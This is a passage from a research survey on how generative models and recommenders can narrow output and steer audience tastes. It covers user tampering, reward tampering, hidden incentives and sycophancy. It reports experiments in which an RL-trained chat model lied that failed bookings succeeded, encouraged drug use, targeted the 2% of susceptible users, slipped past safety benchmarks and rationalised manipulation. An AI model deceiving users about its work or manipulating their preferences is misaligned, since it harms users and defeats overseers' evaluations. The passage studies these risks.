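A competitor could hire people to pick outputs that ordinary users dislike. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, analyse this attack for an audience whose taste is fixed. Users' average reward still rises if the attackers' picks are random or positively correlated with genuine taste. If the correlation is negative, the reward is no longer guaranteed to rise and can fall or oscillate. Wei and Zhang also show that adding real data is not a sufficient defence, because the attackers' picks remain in the rest of the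 training data.

Their attack reverses a limited number of recorded preferences, chosen to do the most damage. With a fixed audience, the damage in the two-item case would be temporary, because genuine users would go back to picking B once the attackers left. An audience whose tastes shift with the model's output may not recover. For example, if A and B begin with equal shares and hired users push A to 55% in a single round, the shares match the starting point of the table, and A goes on to win without further help.

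### How reference data changes the outcome

With enough reference data, the many equilibria give way to one. Wei and colleagues prove that the model and taste converge to the same point from any start if

$$\eta\,(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, \qquad L_p = 2e^{2\tau}(2+e^{2\tau}), \quad L_w = 2\tau e^{4\tau}$$

$L_p$ limits how much the retrained model changes in response to a change in the previous model, and $L_w$ limits how much it changes in response to a change in taste. If taste were fixed, the condition would be only $\eta L_p < 1$, so the extra term accounts for the additional reference data needed when taste changes.

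The condition is extremely conservative. At a sharpness of 1, it requires users' picks to make up less than 0.3% of the training data. The two-item case needs much less reference data. If the reference data contain equal amounts of A and B, a direct calculation shows that the model always returns to an even split when users' picks make up less than two-thirds of the training data. Above two-thirds, the even split becomes unstable and one item again makes up most of the output.

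Reference data stabilise the loop but do not preserve the audience's original taste. In this model, whoever chooses the reference data largely determines what the audience comes to like. Suppose that half the training data are users' picks and the reference data are 40% A and 60% B. Whatever the audience's starting taste, A ends up with 33% of the output and taste for A ends up at 0.33, so the loop exaggerates the imbalance in the reference data.

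Wei and colleagues treat that choice as a design problem in which the aim is to find the cheapest reference data that keep certain kinds of work above a minimum share. They call this steering, by which they mean the designer's control over the outcome; the method doesn't reward the generator for changing taste. It assumes the worst case, in which users never pick the protected works. If a third of the training data is reference data and 24% of the reference data is frogs, then frogs make up at least 8% of all the training data, whatever users choose. This minimum holds even if the theory of taste is wrong, but it does depend on the model reproducing its training data accurately.

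### The experiments

Wei and colleagues tested the theory with real generators but simulated users. In each of the main experiment's 20 rounds, an image model pretrained on CIFAR-10 produced 10,000 pictures, a classifier supplied the features, the choice rule selected 5,000 pictures, and the researchers retrained the model on those. When the simulated audience initially liked only airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95%. When it initially liked cats, cats came to dominate in the same way.

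When reference data, real photographs divided evenly among the classes, made up half the training data, airplanes levelled off at around 50%. When it made up 90%, all ten classes stayed close to equal, whether the audience initially preferred airplanes or cats. The sharpness in these runs was 5. At that sharpness, the theorem applies only if users' picks make up no more than about one part in ten billion of the training data, so the runs were stable far outside the range it covers.

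A diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise, narrowed more slowly. Airplanes reached 58–59% after ten rounds in each of three runs, and the pictures became blurry as errors built up. The researchers also retrained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on AG News, a set of news texts on four topics. Without reference data, an audience that preferred sports pushed sports stories above 90% of the output within ten rounds.

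The design method worked better for images than for text. Wei and colleagues set a minimum share of 8% for each of four image classes, and after 20 rounds the shares were between 8.4% and 11.3%. The reference data cost about a third less than an evenly balanced set that also met the target. For text, they aimed to keep world news at 15% but reached 14%, even after adjusting the method for GPT-2's errors. GPT-2 didn't reproduce the mix of topics it was trained on, which weakens the guarantee that depends on accurate copying.

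These experiments mainly test selection and barely test the theorem's claim that taste also converges. The main runs used $\beta = 0.01$, so after 20 rounds the audience kept 82% of its original taste ($0.99^{20}$). In the runs with 90% real photographs, the two models came to produce similar pictures, but one audience still mostly wanted airplanes and the other mostly wanted cats.

With faster adaptation ($\beta = 0.3$), the model narrowed more slowly because its balanced early output shifted the audience's taste away from airplanes before airplanes began to dominate. Airplanes still gained in the end, and none of the reported runs reproduces the reversal in the two-item example, in which the audience's early favourite loses.

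### How much depends on the assumptions

The taste equation is the least certain part of the theory. Wei and colleagues support it by citing studies in which AI writing assistants changed people's prose, made their writing less varied or shifted their opinions on a topic. These findings make it plausible that exposure changes people, but they concern what people write and believe, not what they enjoy.

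The equation also makes taste follow the model's average output, with nothing pulling it back toward where it began. At $\beta = 0.5$, the original taste has a weight of 0.1% after ten rounds. In the last section's story example, by contrast, half of the readers' taste always stayed where it began. With that rule in the two-item case, A falls below half of the output in round 5 and B wins. Childhood reading, friends' recommendations or a rival service could all anchor taste in this way, so a generator that supplies a small part of what people read should be much less likely to reverse their preferences.

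The model also assumes that people never tire of repetition. An audience that receives only A likes A as much as it can. Wei and colleagues discuss versions in which taste adapts more slowly when the gap between taste and output is large or when the works are unfamiliar. In all of them, taste still moves toward the output, and the single-item equilibria remain. If people grew bored with A, they would pick B whenever it appeared, and a generative model that produced almost nothing but A would no longer be stable.

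Treating the audience as one person matters just as much, because a taste of 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B could mean that everyone slightly prefers B, or that 45% of people want only A and 55% want only B. In the divided case, with fixed tastes and no reference data, both kinds of story survive because the people who want only the rarer kind keep picking it, and A settles at about 39% of the output.

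This diversity disappears if both groups adapt to the same output. Wei and colleagues give equations for several groups but leave open whether their tastes converge. The taste equation implies that they do if all groups adapt at the same speed. Each round moves every group toward the same average, so the difference between any two groups is multiplied by $1-\beta$. At $\beta = 0.5$, ten rounds reduce the difference to about a thousandth, leaving in effect a single audience that can settle on a single item. Training a separate model for each group would remove this pull toward a common taste, though each group could then narrow to an item of its own.

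## User tampering: when changing the audience pays

In the last section's two-item example, story A took over even though retraining gave it no credit for the taste it created. Suppose the developer instead trains a generator to maximise ratings over a whole year. A story published in January then earns credit for the ratings of later stories, and one way to raise those ratings is to change readers' tastes.

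Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2023, first circulated in 2021). They write about recommender systems, which choose among existing posts or films instead of making new ones, but their argument also applies to generators with a few changes. The argument relies on a causal influence diagram.

### Causal influence diagrams

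A causal influence diagram shows which parts of a decision problem can affect which others. A square stands for a decision the system makes, a diamond for the reward it tries to maximise, and a circle for anything else that matters, such as a user's opinions. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the system knows when it decides.

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw a causal diagram of a recommender that earns reward from clicks. One arrow runs directly from the posts to the clicks, since people click on posts that interest them. Two more arrows form an indirect route, from the posts to the user's opinions and from those opinions to the clicks. The designers want the recommender to use the direct route, but it could also raise clicks by changing the user's opinions. For instance, it could show posts that stir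 up strong emotions if emotional users are easier to predict.

The system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if its effect on $X$, taken alone, matters to its reward. Formally, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ and some decision $d$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U]$$

given what the system knows when it decides. Here $U$ is the reward and $U_{X_d}$ is the reward if $X$ took the value that $d$ would give it while the system's actual decision stayed the same. If $X$ is the user's opinion, this means imagining a user who sees today's post but holds the opinions that a different post would have produced.

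Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through $X$ to the reward. If posts change opinions but opinions don't affect the reward, there is no such incentive, however much the opinions change.

An arrow means only that an effect is possible, so a path doesn't prove that an incentive exists or show how strong it is. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a diagram can only rule out an incentive to influence something.

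### From recommendation to preference to reward

Kasirzadeh and Evans start with two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender's records for them are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. A diagram containing only recommendations, recorded clicks and rewards therefore leaves out users' interests, which affect what they click on next.

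They add a circle for the user's hidden preferences, $\theta$, and an arrow into it from earlier recommendations, because what people read may change what interests them. This creates the path

$$A_t \to \theta_{t+1} \to S_{t+2} \to R_{t+1}$$

from a recommendation $A_t$ through the user's preferences to the next entry in the click record $S$, and so to the reward $R$ for the next recommendation.

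Under their first definition, user tampering is learnable if the recommender can affect the user's preferences and can increase its expected reward by doing so. Under their second, a trained recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations could not affect preferences.

The comparison in the second definition separates steering from drift. A system that would make the same choices if taste were fixed may still change its users' taste, but only as a side effect. The definition doesn't separate good influence from bad, though. A music service might play accessible jazz first so that a listener will later enjoy difficult jazz. It would have no reason to do this if listening never changed taste, so Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition would count it as tampering, even if the listener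 were grateful.

### The simulation

To test whether a standard algorithm would find such a strategy, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that shows one user 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Every click earns one point. The five simulated users differ in how likely they are to click on each kind of post. The strong left user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and 10% for the other two kinds, while the centrist starts at 40% for centrist posts and 20% for the others. No probability can rise above 75%. The recommender's only inputs are how many posts it has shown from each source and how many clicks they received.

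The researchers trained the recommender with Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each choice in each situation, and then ran it 10,000 times with each user. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the run learning what they liked. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half it switched to left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and the same strategies appeared with four users not used in training. The centrist was the only user whose initial preferences it simply matched.

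Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulation. Each time a left-wing user saw a right-wing post, the program multiplied that user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor averaging more than 1, and it did the same in reverse for right-wing users. No such rule applied to centrists, so the system gained nothing by tampering with them. The researchers based the rule on a greatly simplified version of findings by Christopher Bail and colleagues about exposure to opposing views on social media. The simulation shows that Q-learning finds and uses such an effect when one exists, but it gives no evidence about how easily real people's preferences change.

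A simple calculation shows how the strategy can win more clicks. Suppose the factor is always 1.1 (a value chosen here for illustration) and the recommender has already identified the strong left user. Thirty left-wing posts would bring 12 clicks on average. Seven right-wing posts followed by 23 left-wing ones would bring about 18, because the first seven raise the chance of a click on each left-wing post from 40% to the 75% limit. With only eight posts to show, the recommender would get the most clicks by showing only left-wing ones.

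In the simulation, a simple rule earned similar rewards to the algorithm. It recommended the first ten posts at random, then stuck with the source that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans treat this rule as one that did not exploit tampering, and find it worrying that the algorithm kept converging on tampering when the rule did almost as well. But about three in ten random posts come from the opposing side, so the rule also polarised its users and earned rewards from the result. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much a recommender would lose by leaving preferences as they were.

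Sparr (2022) goes further in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis inspired by this work, by deliberately rewarding simulated recommenders for manipulation. Sparr does not claim that such tampering is happening now, or even that current methods could achieve it.

### The same diagram for stories and songs

In a diagram for a generator of serial fiction, the square is a chapter and the diamonds are the ratings of that chapter and the next. A chapter can affect ratings by three routes:

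$$C_1 \to R_1 \qquad\quad C_1 \to P_2 \to R_2 \qquad\quad C_1 \to T_2 \to R_2$$

$C_1$ is the first chapter, $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the ratings of the first two chapters, $P_2$ is the plot so far, and $T_2$ is the readers' taste when they reach the second chapter.

A model can also raise later reward through the plot, a route with no counterpart in Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram. A slow first chapter may score badly but make the second much better, because readers now know who the murderer's sister is. Nobody's taste has changed, so in serial fiction, giving up early reward for later reward is weak evidence of steering. It is stronger evidence with separate songs, which have no plot to set up. To test whether taste has changed, a researcher could give the readers an unrelated story told in the same manner. If they enjoy it more than they would have before the serial, their taste has changed.

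A generator can gain from steering its audience's taste only if its works affect that taste, some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, and the same audience returns. In the earlier example of demanding stories, the difficulty term made some tastes easier to satisfy. A generator of wedding speeches could gain little by changing its customers' taste, because few of them come back.

Finally, training must credit earlier works for later reward. If a preference model scores each song separately, a song gets no credit for how listeners respond to the next one. The next section, on hidden and revealed incentives, covers whether a model can get this credit indirectly when a developer picks the version that did best in a long product test.

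Even with all of this in place, the later gain has to exceed the early cost. Suppose a generator writes $n$ stories that each earn $c$ fewer stars than they could have, and every later story then earns $g$ more stars. If a share $\rho$ of readers returns for each new story and the series has no planned end, steering raises the total when

$$\rho^{\,n} > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

For ten stories with cliffhangers that each cost 0.2 stars, and a later gain of 0.3 stars per story, more than 91.2% of readers must return each time. A return rate of 95% is enough. But if training also discounts reward by 5% with each story, the effective rate falls to about 90%, and steering no longer pays. (The formula assumes that all readers are equally likely to leave, although those who dislike cliffhangers would probably go first.)

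*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result about long horizons. It applies to a system that can irreversibly change a person's preferences and is rewarded at each moment according to the preferences the person has then. If the best achievable long-run average reward is higher after the change, then over a long enough period every optimal policy makes the change. In the paper's example, a recommender can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who hates them. The first one loses the recommender 100 points but turns Bob into a believer, and each later one earns it 100, so its total is positive from the third step on.

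A shorter horizon would remove this incentive, but not every harmful influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets clicks now but erodes trust later. A recommender that optimizes only one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon would count the lost trust against it.

### Changing the reader or changing the score

Is a generator that makes its audience easier to please tampering with its own reward? Everitt, Hutter and colleagues study reward-function tampering, in which a system changes the rule that scores outcomes. In one of their examples, a simulated robot is meant to collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user would correct the mistake, while stepping on a certain tile makes diamonds count as well as rocks. The best strategy for a standard reinforcement learner is to step on the tile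 and then collect both.

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that user tampering differs from reward-function tampering. In their simulation, a click is always worth one point, but the frequency of the user's clicks changes. They treat the user as part of the environment, like the weather for a delivery robot, and describe user tampering as tampering with how the environment responds. The distinction matters because several remedies for reward-function tampering assume a correct standard that the system cannot affect, and a user's preferences don't provide one.

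A generator with a preference model doesn't fit neatly into either category. While the developer trains it against a fixed preference model, nothing it writes can change the scoring rule. But if the developer releases it, collects ratings and refits the preference model, the path becomes

$$\text{stories} \to \text{readers' taste} \to \text{ratings} \to \text{preference model} \to \text{reward}$$

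Readers' taste is part of the environment, while the preference model is the reward function. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues use the term feedback tampering for influence on how a reward function is trained or updated, but only if that influence breaks a condition the designers were relying on. After readers' taste has changed, the preference model is still accurate if the developer wants it to follow their current taste, whatever caused it, but not if the developer wants a standard independent of the generator.

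The way this generator raises its reward is better described as user tampering, because the ratings are honest but the people giving them have changed. A story that ends with a plea for five stars would be feedback tampering alone, since the plea might raise the rating without making anyone like such stories more. Better-designed rating forms could reduce the effect of the plea, but they would still accurately record a real change in taste. Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that retraining may not undo the influence, because people whose preferences have changed may ask for more of the same.

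### Does competition remove the incentive?

If a thousand creators supply the same audience and one of them uses ten stories to teach readers to love cliffhangers, that creator does all the work, but readers bring their new taste to everyone else's stories too. *Performative Prediction* (2023) compares a firm without influence to a price taker in economics, which must accept market conditions as they are. In the idealised market that Hardt and colleagues analysed, every firm ends up in that position as the number of firms grows.

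Suppose that a generator's influence on taste is proportional to its share of people's reading. In the cliffhanger example, a generator that supplies a tenth of that reading would then gain 0.03 stars per later story instead of 0.3, and steering would be worthwhile only if more than 98.6% of readers returned each time. The objection therefore looks sound for a small creator whose readers read widely.

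But a company's incentive to change a reader's tastes depends on its share of that reader's reading, which can be very different from its share of the market. An app with 1% of all readers may write nearly everything its subscribers read. Hardt and colleagues' result assumes that people choose among firms at random, whereas subscribers return to the same one. Readers may also acquire a taste for something that rivals can't easily supply, such as a particular cast of characters, so the later reward goes to the generator that created the taste.

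The platform that distributes creators' work is also not part of the competition among them. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the posts came from three separate sources, but the recommender was rewarded for every click. It could use right-wing posts to raise the clicks on left-wing ones, which the right-wing source would have no reason to do. A model that thousands of apparently independent authors use would be in a similar position if its developer trained it on the combined response to all their books. Hardt and colleagues note that firms with common owners could regain the influence they lose through competition.

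Competition does not guarantee good work, even where it leaves creators with nothing to gain by changing their audience's taste. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators who compete for places in a ranking and can invest in quality or in tricks that attract clicks. When users differ, ranking by engagement can give them significantly lower quality on average than ranking by investment in quality. *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (2026) likewise cites economic models in which competition for fragmented attention lowers the quality of information.

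## Whether a model trained offline can acquire the incentive

Developers usually build several versions of a generator and keep the one that does best with real audiences. Choosing this way may reward a generator for the tastes its works create, even if its training does not.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this idea on deliberately simple learning problems. They coined the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a learning system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. Sometimes the shift is intended, as with a collision alarm that changes its own data by preventing crashes. It becomes a problem when the designers wanted the system to do well by other means. For example, a news recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks could improve its score by getting better at predicting or by ending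 up with readers who are easier to predict.

In their terms, an incentive is present if the behaviour would improve the system's performance. The training method reveals the incentive if training would produce the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and experience, and hides it otherwise. The trained system pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. The recommender has an incentive to drive away readers who are hard to predict, but training on one click at a time hides it. Even if training revealed the incentive, the recommender might not pursue it, because it may be too hard to learn which articles would drive those readers away.

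People's preferences can still drift when the incentive to change them is hidden from the model. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive to rewarding a model for keeping preferences as they are, because people also change their minds in response to good arguments.

### Two unit tests

The researchers built two small tests in which a system can do better either as intended or by changing its own future inputs. In the prediction test, the system guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round and removes the first number's variance from the error in the next. If that variance is larger than 0.25, guessing this way lowers the total error over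 time, and a system that does so fails the test.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by one point. An agent that always defects therefore earns −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. The researchers trained the agent only on the current round's reward, so it should defect. Cooperation counts as failure because the agent gives up reward now to improve its later circumstances.

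Ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop that selects among learners by their results. They used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The training inside each learner stayed short-sighted, but large populations now often failed the tests. A large population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to sacrifice present reward, and frequent selection gives that learner more chances to spread.

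Part of the explanation is that an agent's score at the end of an interval depends on what it did earlier in the interval. When the researchers used a different outer loop, which optimised total reward over the interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one round. Population-based training produced cooperation even when the interval was a single round, so there must also be another cause. The researchers suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperators tend to be in better circumstances when selection happens.

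That correlation can mislead a learner that has no outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, a Q-learning agent trained only on immediate reward learned to cooperate most of the time. But the researchers had to start it in favourable circumstances and give it an artificial memory of defecting and losing half a point; otherwise it always learned to defect.

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy, context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. The benefit of a learner's sacrifice then goes to whichever learner arrives next. Context swapping brought failures close to the level of ordinary training in both tests, although agents in the smallest population still cooperated up to 20% of the time when selection happened every round.

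### A simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article each reader would choose and put one at the top of the page. They designed the simulation so that seeing an article at the top increased that type of reader's interest in similar articles (concept shift), and readers who liked the top article became more likely to return (covariate shift). They ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, with and without population-based training, which selected the most accurate recommenders every ten steps.

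With selection, accuracy rose sooner and readers' interests moved faster and further. The mix of readers also changed faster, and after a few hundred steps a single type typically made up the whole audience. Faster learning alone would shift readers sooner, so the researchers compared the amount of shift at equal levels of accuracy. The selected recommenders caused more shift than the others above 60% accuracy and less below it, which suggests that only fairly good recommenders could exploit their influence.

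This evidence is weaker than the unit tests. The comparison averages over early and late stages of many runs, and it can't show that a recommender put an article at the top because of its effect on readers. The pattern also depended on the mix of readers changing faster than individual readers' interests. This makes it less useful to anyone worried mainly about taste, because the departure of dissatisfied readers explains more of it.

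Context swapping left the shift under selection much the same and made learning worse when there was no selection. All copies of the service started with the same readers, but the readers' interests diverged as the recommenders influenced them, so what a recommender learned in one copy could be wrong in the next. Krueger and colleagues consider the method unsuited to this kind of environment.

### One training run on fixed ratings

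A generator has the least opportunity to learn to steer its readers' tastes if its developer collects ratings once, fits a preference model, trains the generator and stops. No reader sees its output during training, so the incentive to steer is absent then. The incentive may exist after release, when readers who are easier to please would rate its output more highly, but by then there is no further training through which the generator could learn to respond to it.

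A generator trained offline can still learn to flatter. Language models tend to affirm a user's view even when it is wrong, which is called sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimising against a fixed reward increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the original model's high-scoring answers. A story generator might similarly learn that raters reward praise of people like themselves. It would exploit a weakness its raters already had, without needing to change them.

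However, fixed data can record how tastes change. Suppose the developer keeps each reader's ratings in order for a year, and the records show that people who have finished ten cliffhangers rate the eleventh more highly. If the developer trains a generator to maximise predicted ratings over a whole year, and the predictions take reading history into account, the generator could learn to steer readers' tastes without interacting with readers during training. Offline training therefore protects against steering only if the reward for each work leaves out its effect on how readers respond to later works.

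A developer could use long sequences but score every work by the reader's original preferences. That removes the reward for making readers easier to please, but it can cause another problem. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which a developer fits a reward model to the present preferences of Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The developer then uses the reward model to train a therapy chatbot in long simulated conversations. The chatbot may encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

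### Repeated batches of new ratings

If the developer keeps collecting ratings and retraining, there is an incentive to steer readers' tastes, because readers who have become easier to please will give later versions higher ratings. But each round of training credits each work only for its ratings in the current batch, so it doesn't reward a work for raising later ratings. Tastes can still drift, as in the example of demanding stories.

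The correlation that misled the Q-learning agent could weaken this protection. For example, a service might have given some readers cliffhangers all year and others none, and the cliffhanger readers might now love them. If the preference model doesn't take reading history into account, it will attribute the high ratings to the cliffhangers alone, although earlier cliffhangers produced part of that enthusiasm. The generator would then write more cliffhangers even for new readers, who may not like them yet. The Q-learning agent needed a contrived start, so this is a possibility to check for rather than expect.

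*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) documents a large loop of this kind at Meta, covering 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, the team collected new conversations, asked trained annotators to compare possible replies, and updated the preference models before training the next version. During reinforcement learning, the team kept the earlier part of each conversation fixed and optimised only the final reply. The reward for a reply therefore did not depend on how the user felt ten messages or a month later.

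The preference models went out of date quickly. One fitted to data up to September 2024 agreed with the annotators on 72.5% of comparisons from its latest batch, but on only 56–58% from the next three batches. A change in taste could have caused this decline, but so could new conversation topics or new kinds of reply. The team also kept the annotators' guidelines nearly constant, which should have shielded their votes from some of the changes in what users liked.

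Nie and colleagues also found that a style can spread without reward. They removed all emojis from replies before the preference model scored the text, so emojis could not directly affect the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. If users came to expect emojis as a result, their taste would have changed even though training did not reward emojis.

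### Choosing between versions by long tests

A product test can reveal an incentive that does not show during training. Suppose the company in the example of demanding stories gives a version set at 0.8 and an easier version set at 0.5 to separate random groups of readers. At first everyone's taste is 1, and the 0.8 version wins with a loss of 0.200 against 0.313. If the test runs until both groups have got used to their stories, the easier version wins with a loss of 0.125 against 0.170. Nobody trained either version to change its readers, but the long test scores each version on readers whose tastes it has changed.

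How long a test must run to favor the easier version depends on how quickly readers' taste changes. If readers cover a tenth of the remaining distance to their new taste each week, the easier version takes the lead in about the tenth week. A company that compares average results over the whole test, instead of the latest week's, would need about half a year to find it ahead. The company can also select the easier version only if it is among the candidates.

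Meta's tests of its role-play characters lasted seven days, usually with about 10% of traffic for each version. Of the eight versions deployed after the public launch, seven increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how often people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them once they had started. If Monday's conversation leads a user to return on Friday, a week-long test can include that effect, which single-reply training cannot do. But a week leaves little time for taste to change, and Nie and colleagues did not measure taste, so better conversation could explain the gains.

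The team also used live tests to choose training methods. It replaced one reinforcement-learning method with another after the new one led people to use the characters 1.52% more often. This resembles population-based training, where selection affects both the current learners and how they learn next. But a company that releases eight versions in nine months selects far less often than an algorithm that compares up to a thousand learners every few steps. The unit tests therefore show that this kind of selection can reveal the incentive, but not how strong the effect would be in an ordinary release process.

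Developers have a good reason to want longer tests. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) says that an April 2025 update made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model "overly supportive but disingenuous" because the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and paid too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* adds that A/B tests before the launch seemed to show that the small number of users who tried the model liked it. A longer test might reveal flattery that people tire of, but it would also favour a version that people come to like only because it has changed them.

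A developer could instead choose between versions of a model by predicted response. Han and colleagues used the heart-predicting preference model to score ten versions of Meta's chat model on the same 10,000 prompts, and the average scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in the live rate of hearts. They suggest using such scores to block releases that would do worse. Readers don't adapt during this check, so a version can't score higher by changing their tastes unless the preference model has already learned that effect from its data. Han and colleagues also hope to optimise for retention and other long-term measures, although they found that these can be much harder to predict.

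Context swapping suggests another test, in which the company swaps the two versions between the groups every week. If taste changes slowly compared with these swaps, both groups settle at about 0.825. The table compares this test with the simpler ones.

| Test | Loss of the 0.8 version | Loss of the 0.5 version | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, before taste changes | 0.200 | 0.313 | 0.8 |
| Long, each group keeps its version | 0.170 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
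| Long, groups exchange versions weekly | 0.161 | 0.168 | 0.8 |

Exchanging versions only just removes the easier version's advantage, and it doesn't protect the original taste. If the company kept testing slightly different versions this way and releasing the winner, the setting would end up at 0.67, exactly where ordinary retraining takes it. Long tests without exchanges would take it to 0.5. The exchanges therefore remove the steering but not the drift that ordinary retraining causes. They may also be impractical for a service that adapts to each reader, because the groups would diverge as the copies of the simulated news service did, and for a serial, which can hardly change its author every week.

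### Training over many sessions with the same reader

A developer who trains a generator on its total reward over many sessions with the same person no longer needs an outer loop to reveal the incentive. Carroll and colleagues call this objective real-time reward. For a series of stories it is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} R_{m_t}(c_t)$$

where $c_t$ is story $t$, $m_t$ is the reader's taste at that point, $R_{m_t}$ is how highly a reader with that taste would rate it and $H$ is the number of stories. When changing $m_t$ would gain more than it costs, steering is both present and revealed.

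To train a generator to steer readers' taste, a developer needs many complete sequences of interaction. Collecting them from real readers could take months per round, so a developer might use simulated readers instead. The generator couldn't learn to steer taste from simulated readers whose taste never changes. If their taste does change, the generator will learn the simulation's assumptions about how taste works, whether or not they are correct.

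*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a short version of this experiment. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already received safety training. In each round, the model talked with users played by another language model, and the researchers retrained it on the conversations that received especially good or bad feedback. They built 128,000 opening situations in four settings: therapy-style conversation, travel booking, advice about risky actions, and political questions.

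Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use when users wanted encouragement, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreed with extreme political views. In most of these cases it exploited what users already wanted or couldn't see, without having to change their preferences. The experiment on risky actions came closer to steering, because users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who did had a good experience that could raise their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the dangers, which made users more likely to take the action.

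That result covers conversations with only two replies from the model, and the researchers built the later reward into their simulated users. They call this setup unrealistic. They also tried training over up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to produce significantly more harmful behaviour than one or two steps did. Williams and colleagues blame their optimisation method and expect the problem to grow as long-horizon methods improve, so their failure in 2024 is poor evidence that a stronger method would fail.

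### Models that already seek approval

A generator might also have acquired the incentive in earlier training. Most large models learn from many kinds of data before anyone trains them to write stories for a particular audience, and one of them might have learned to seek approval in general. It might also be able to infer that people come to like what is familiar and give higher ratings to what they like. A single run on fixed ratings could then produce a generator that steers its audience's tastes after release, even though nothing in that run rewarded steering. Krueger and colleagues' distinction between hidden and revealed incentives applies to a training method, so auditing only the final stage of training would miss this case.

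Researchers disagree about where approval-seeking comes from. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that an early study found sycophancy in models before any feedback training, while a later check of OpenAI's base models did not. It also describes a comparison of 11 language models, which in 48% of cases affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user had taken.

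Seeking approval is not enough to steer taste. A model optimizing for every reader to like today's story would avoid a difficult or unpopular one, even if that story would make readers easier to please next month. To steer taste, the model would also have to optimize for later approval and predict how taste will respond to its stories.

Williams and colleagues found that training can produce a related skill, picking out susceptible people. In one version of the therapy experiment, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the model learned to give it to them while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. A story generator with access to reading histories might similarly steer only the readers whose taste is easiest to change. The audience's average taste would hardly move, so a survey of all readers could miss the change.

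Standard evaluations missed the behaviour in these experiments too. Scores on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks often didn't change, and any differences disappeared when only 2% of users were susceptible. Mixing safety examples into training did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Removing harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking experiment it stopped the model from claiming success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

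When Williams and colleagues let the trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it usually justified manipulation as being for the user's own good. This may not be evidence of a plan, since they caution that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reaches its answer. They did not use written reasoning during training, and suspect the model learned to rationalise whatever training had rewarded.

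### Testing a creative generator

Every experiment that shows a system acting on an incentive to change its own inputs uses an artificial environment or simulated people. Meta's role-play models come closest to a test with real audiences, since they combine short-sighted training with choosing models by a week's engagement, but the team was trying to improve a product and didn't check whether the models steered users' tastes. There appears to be no published experiment in which a generator of stories, music or video learned to change real people's tastes to earn later reward.

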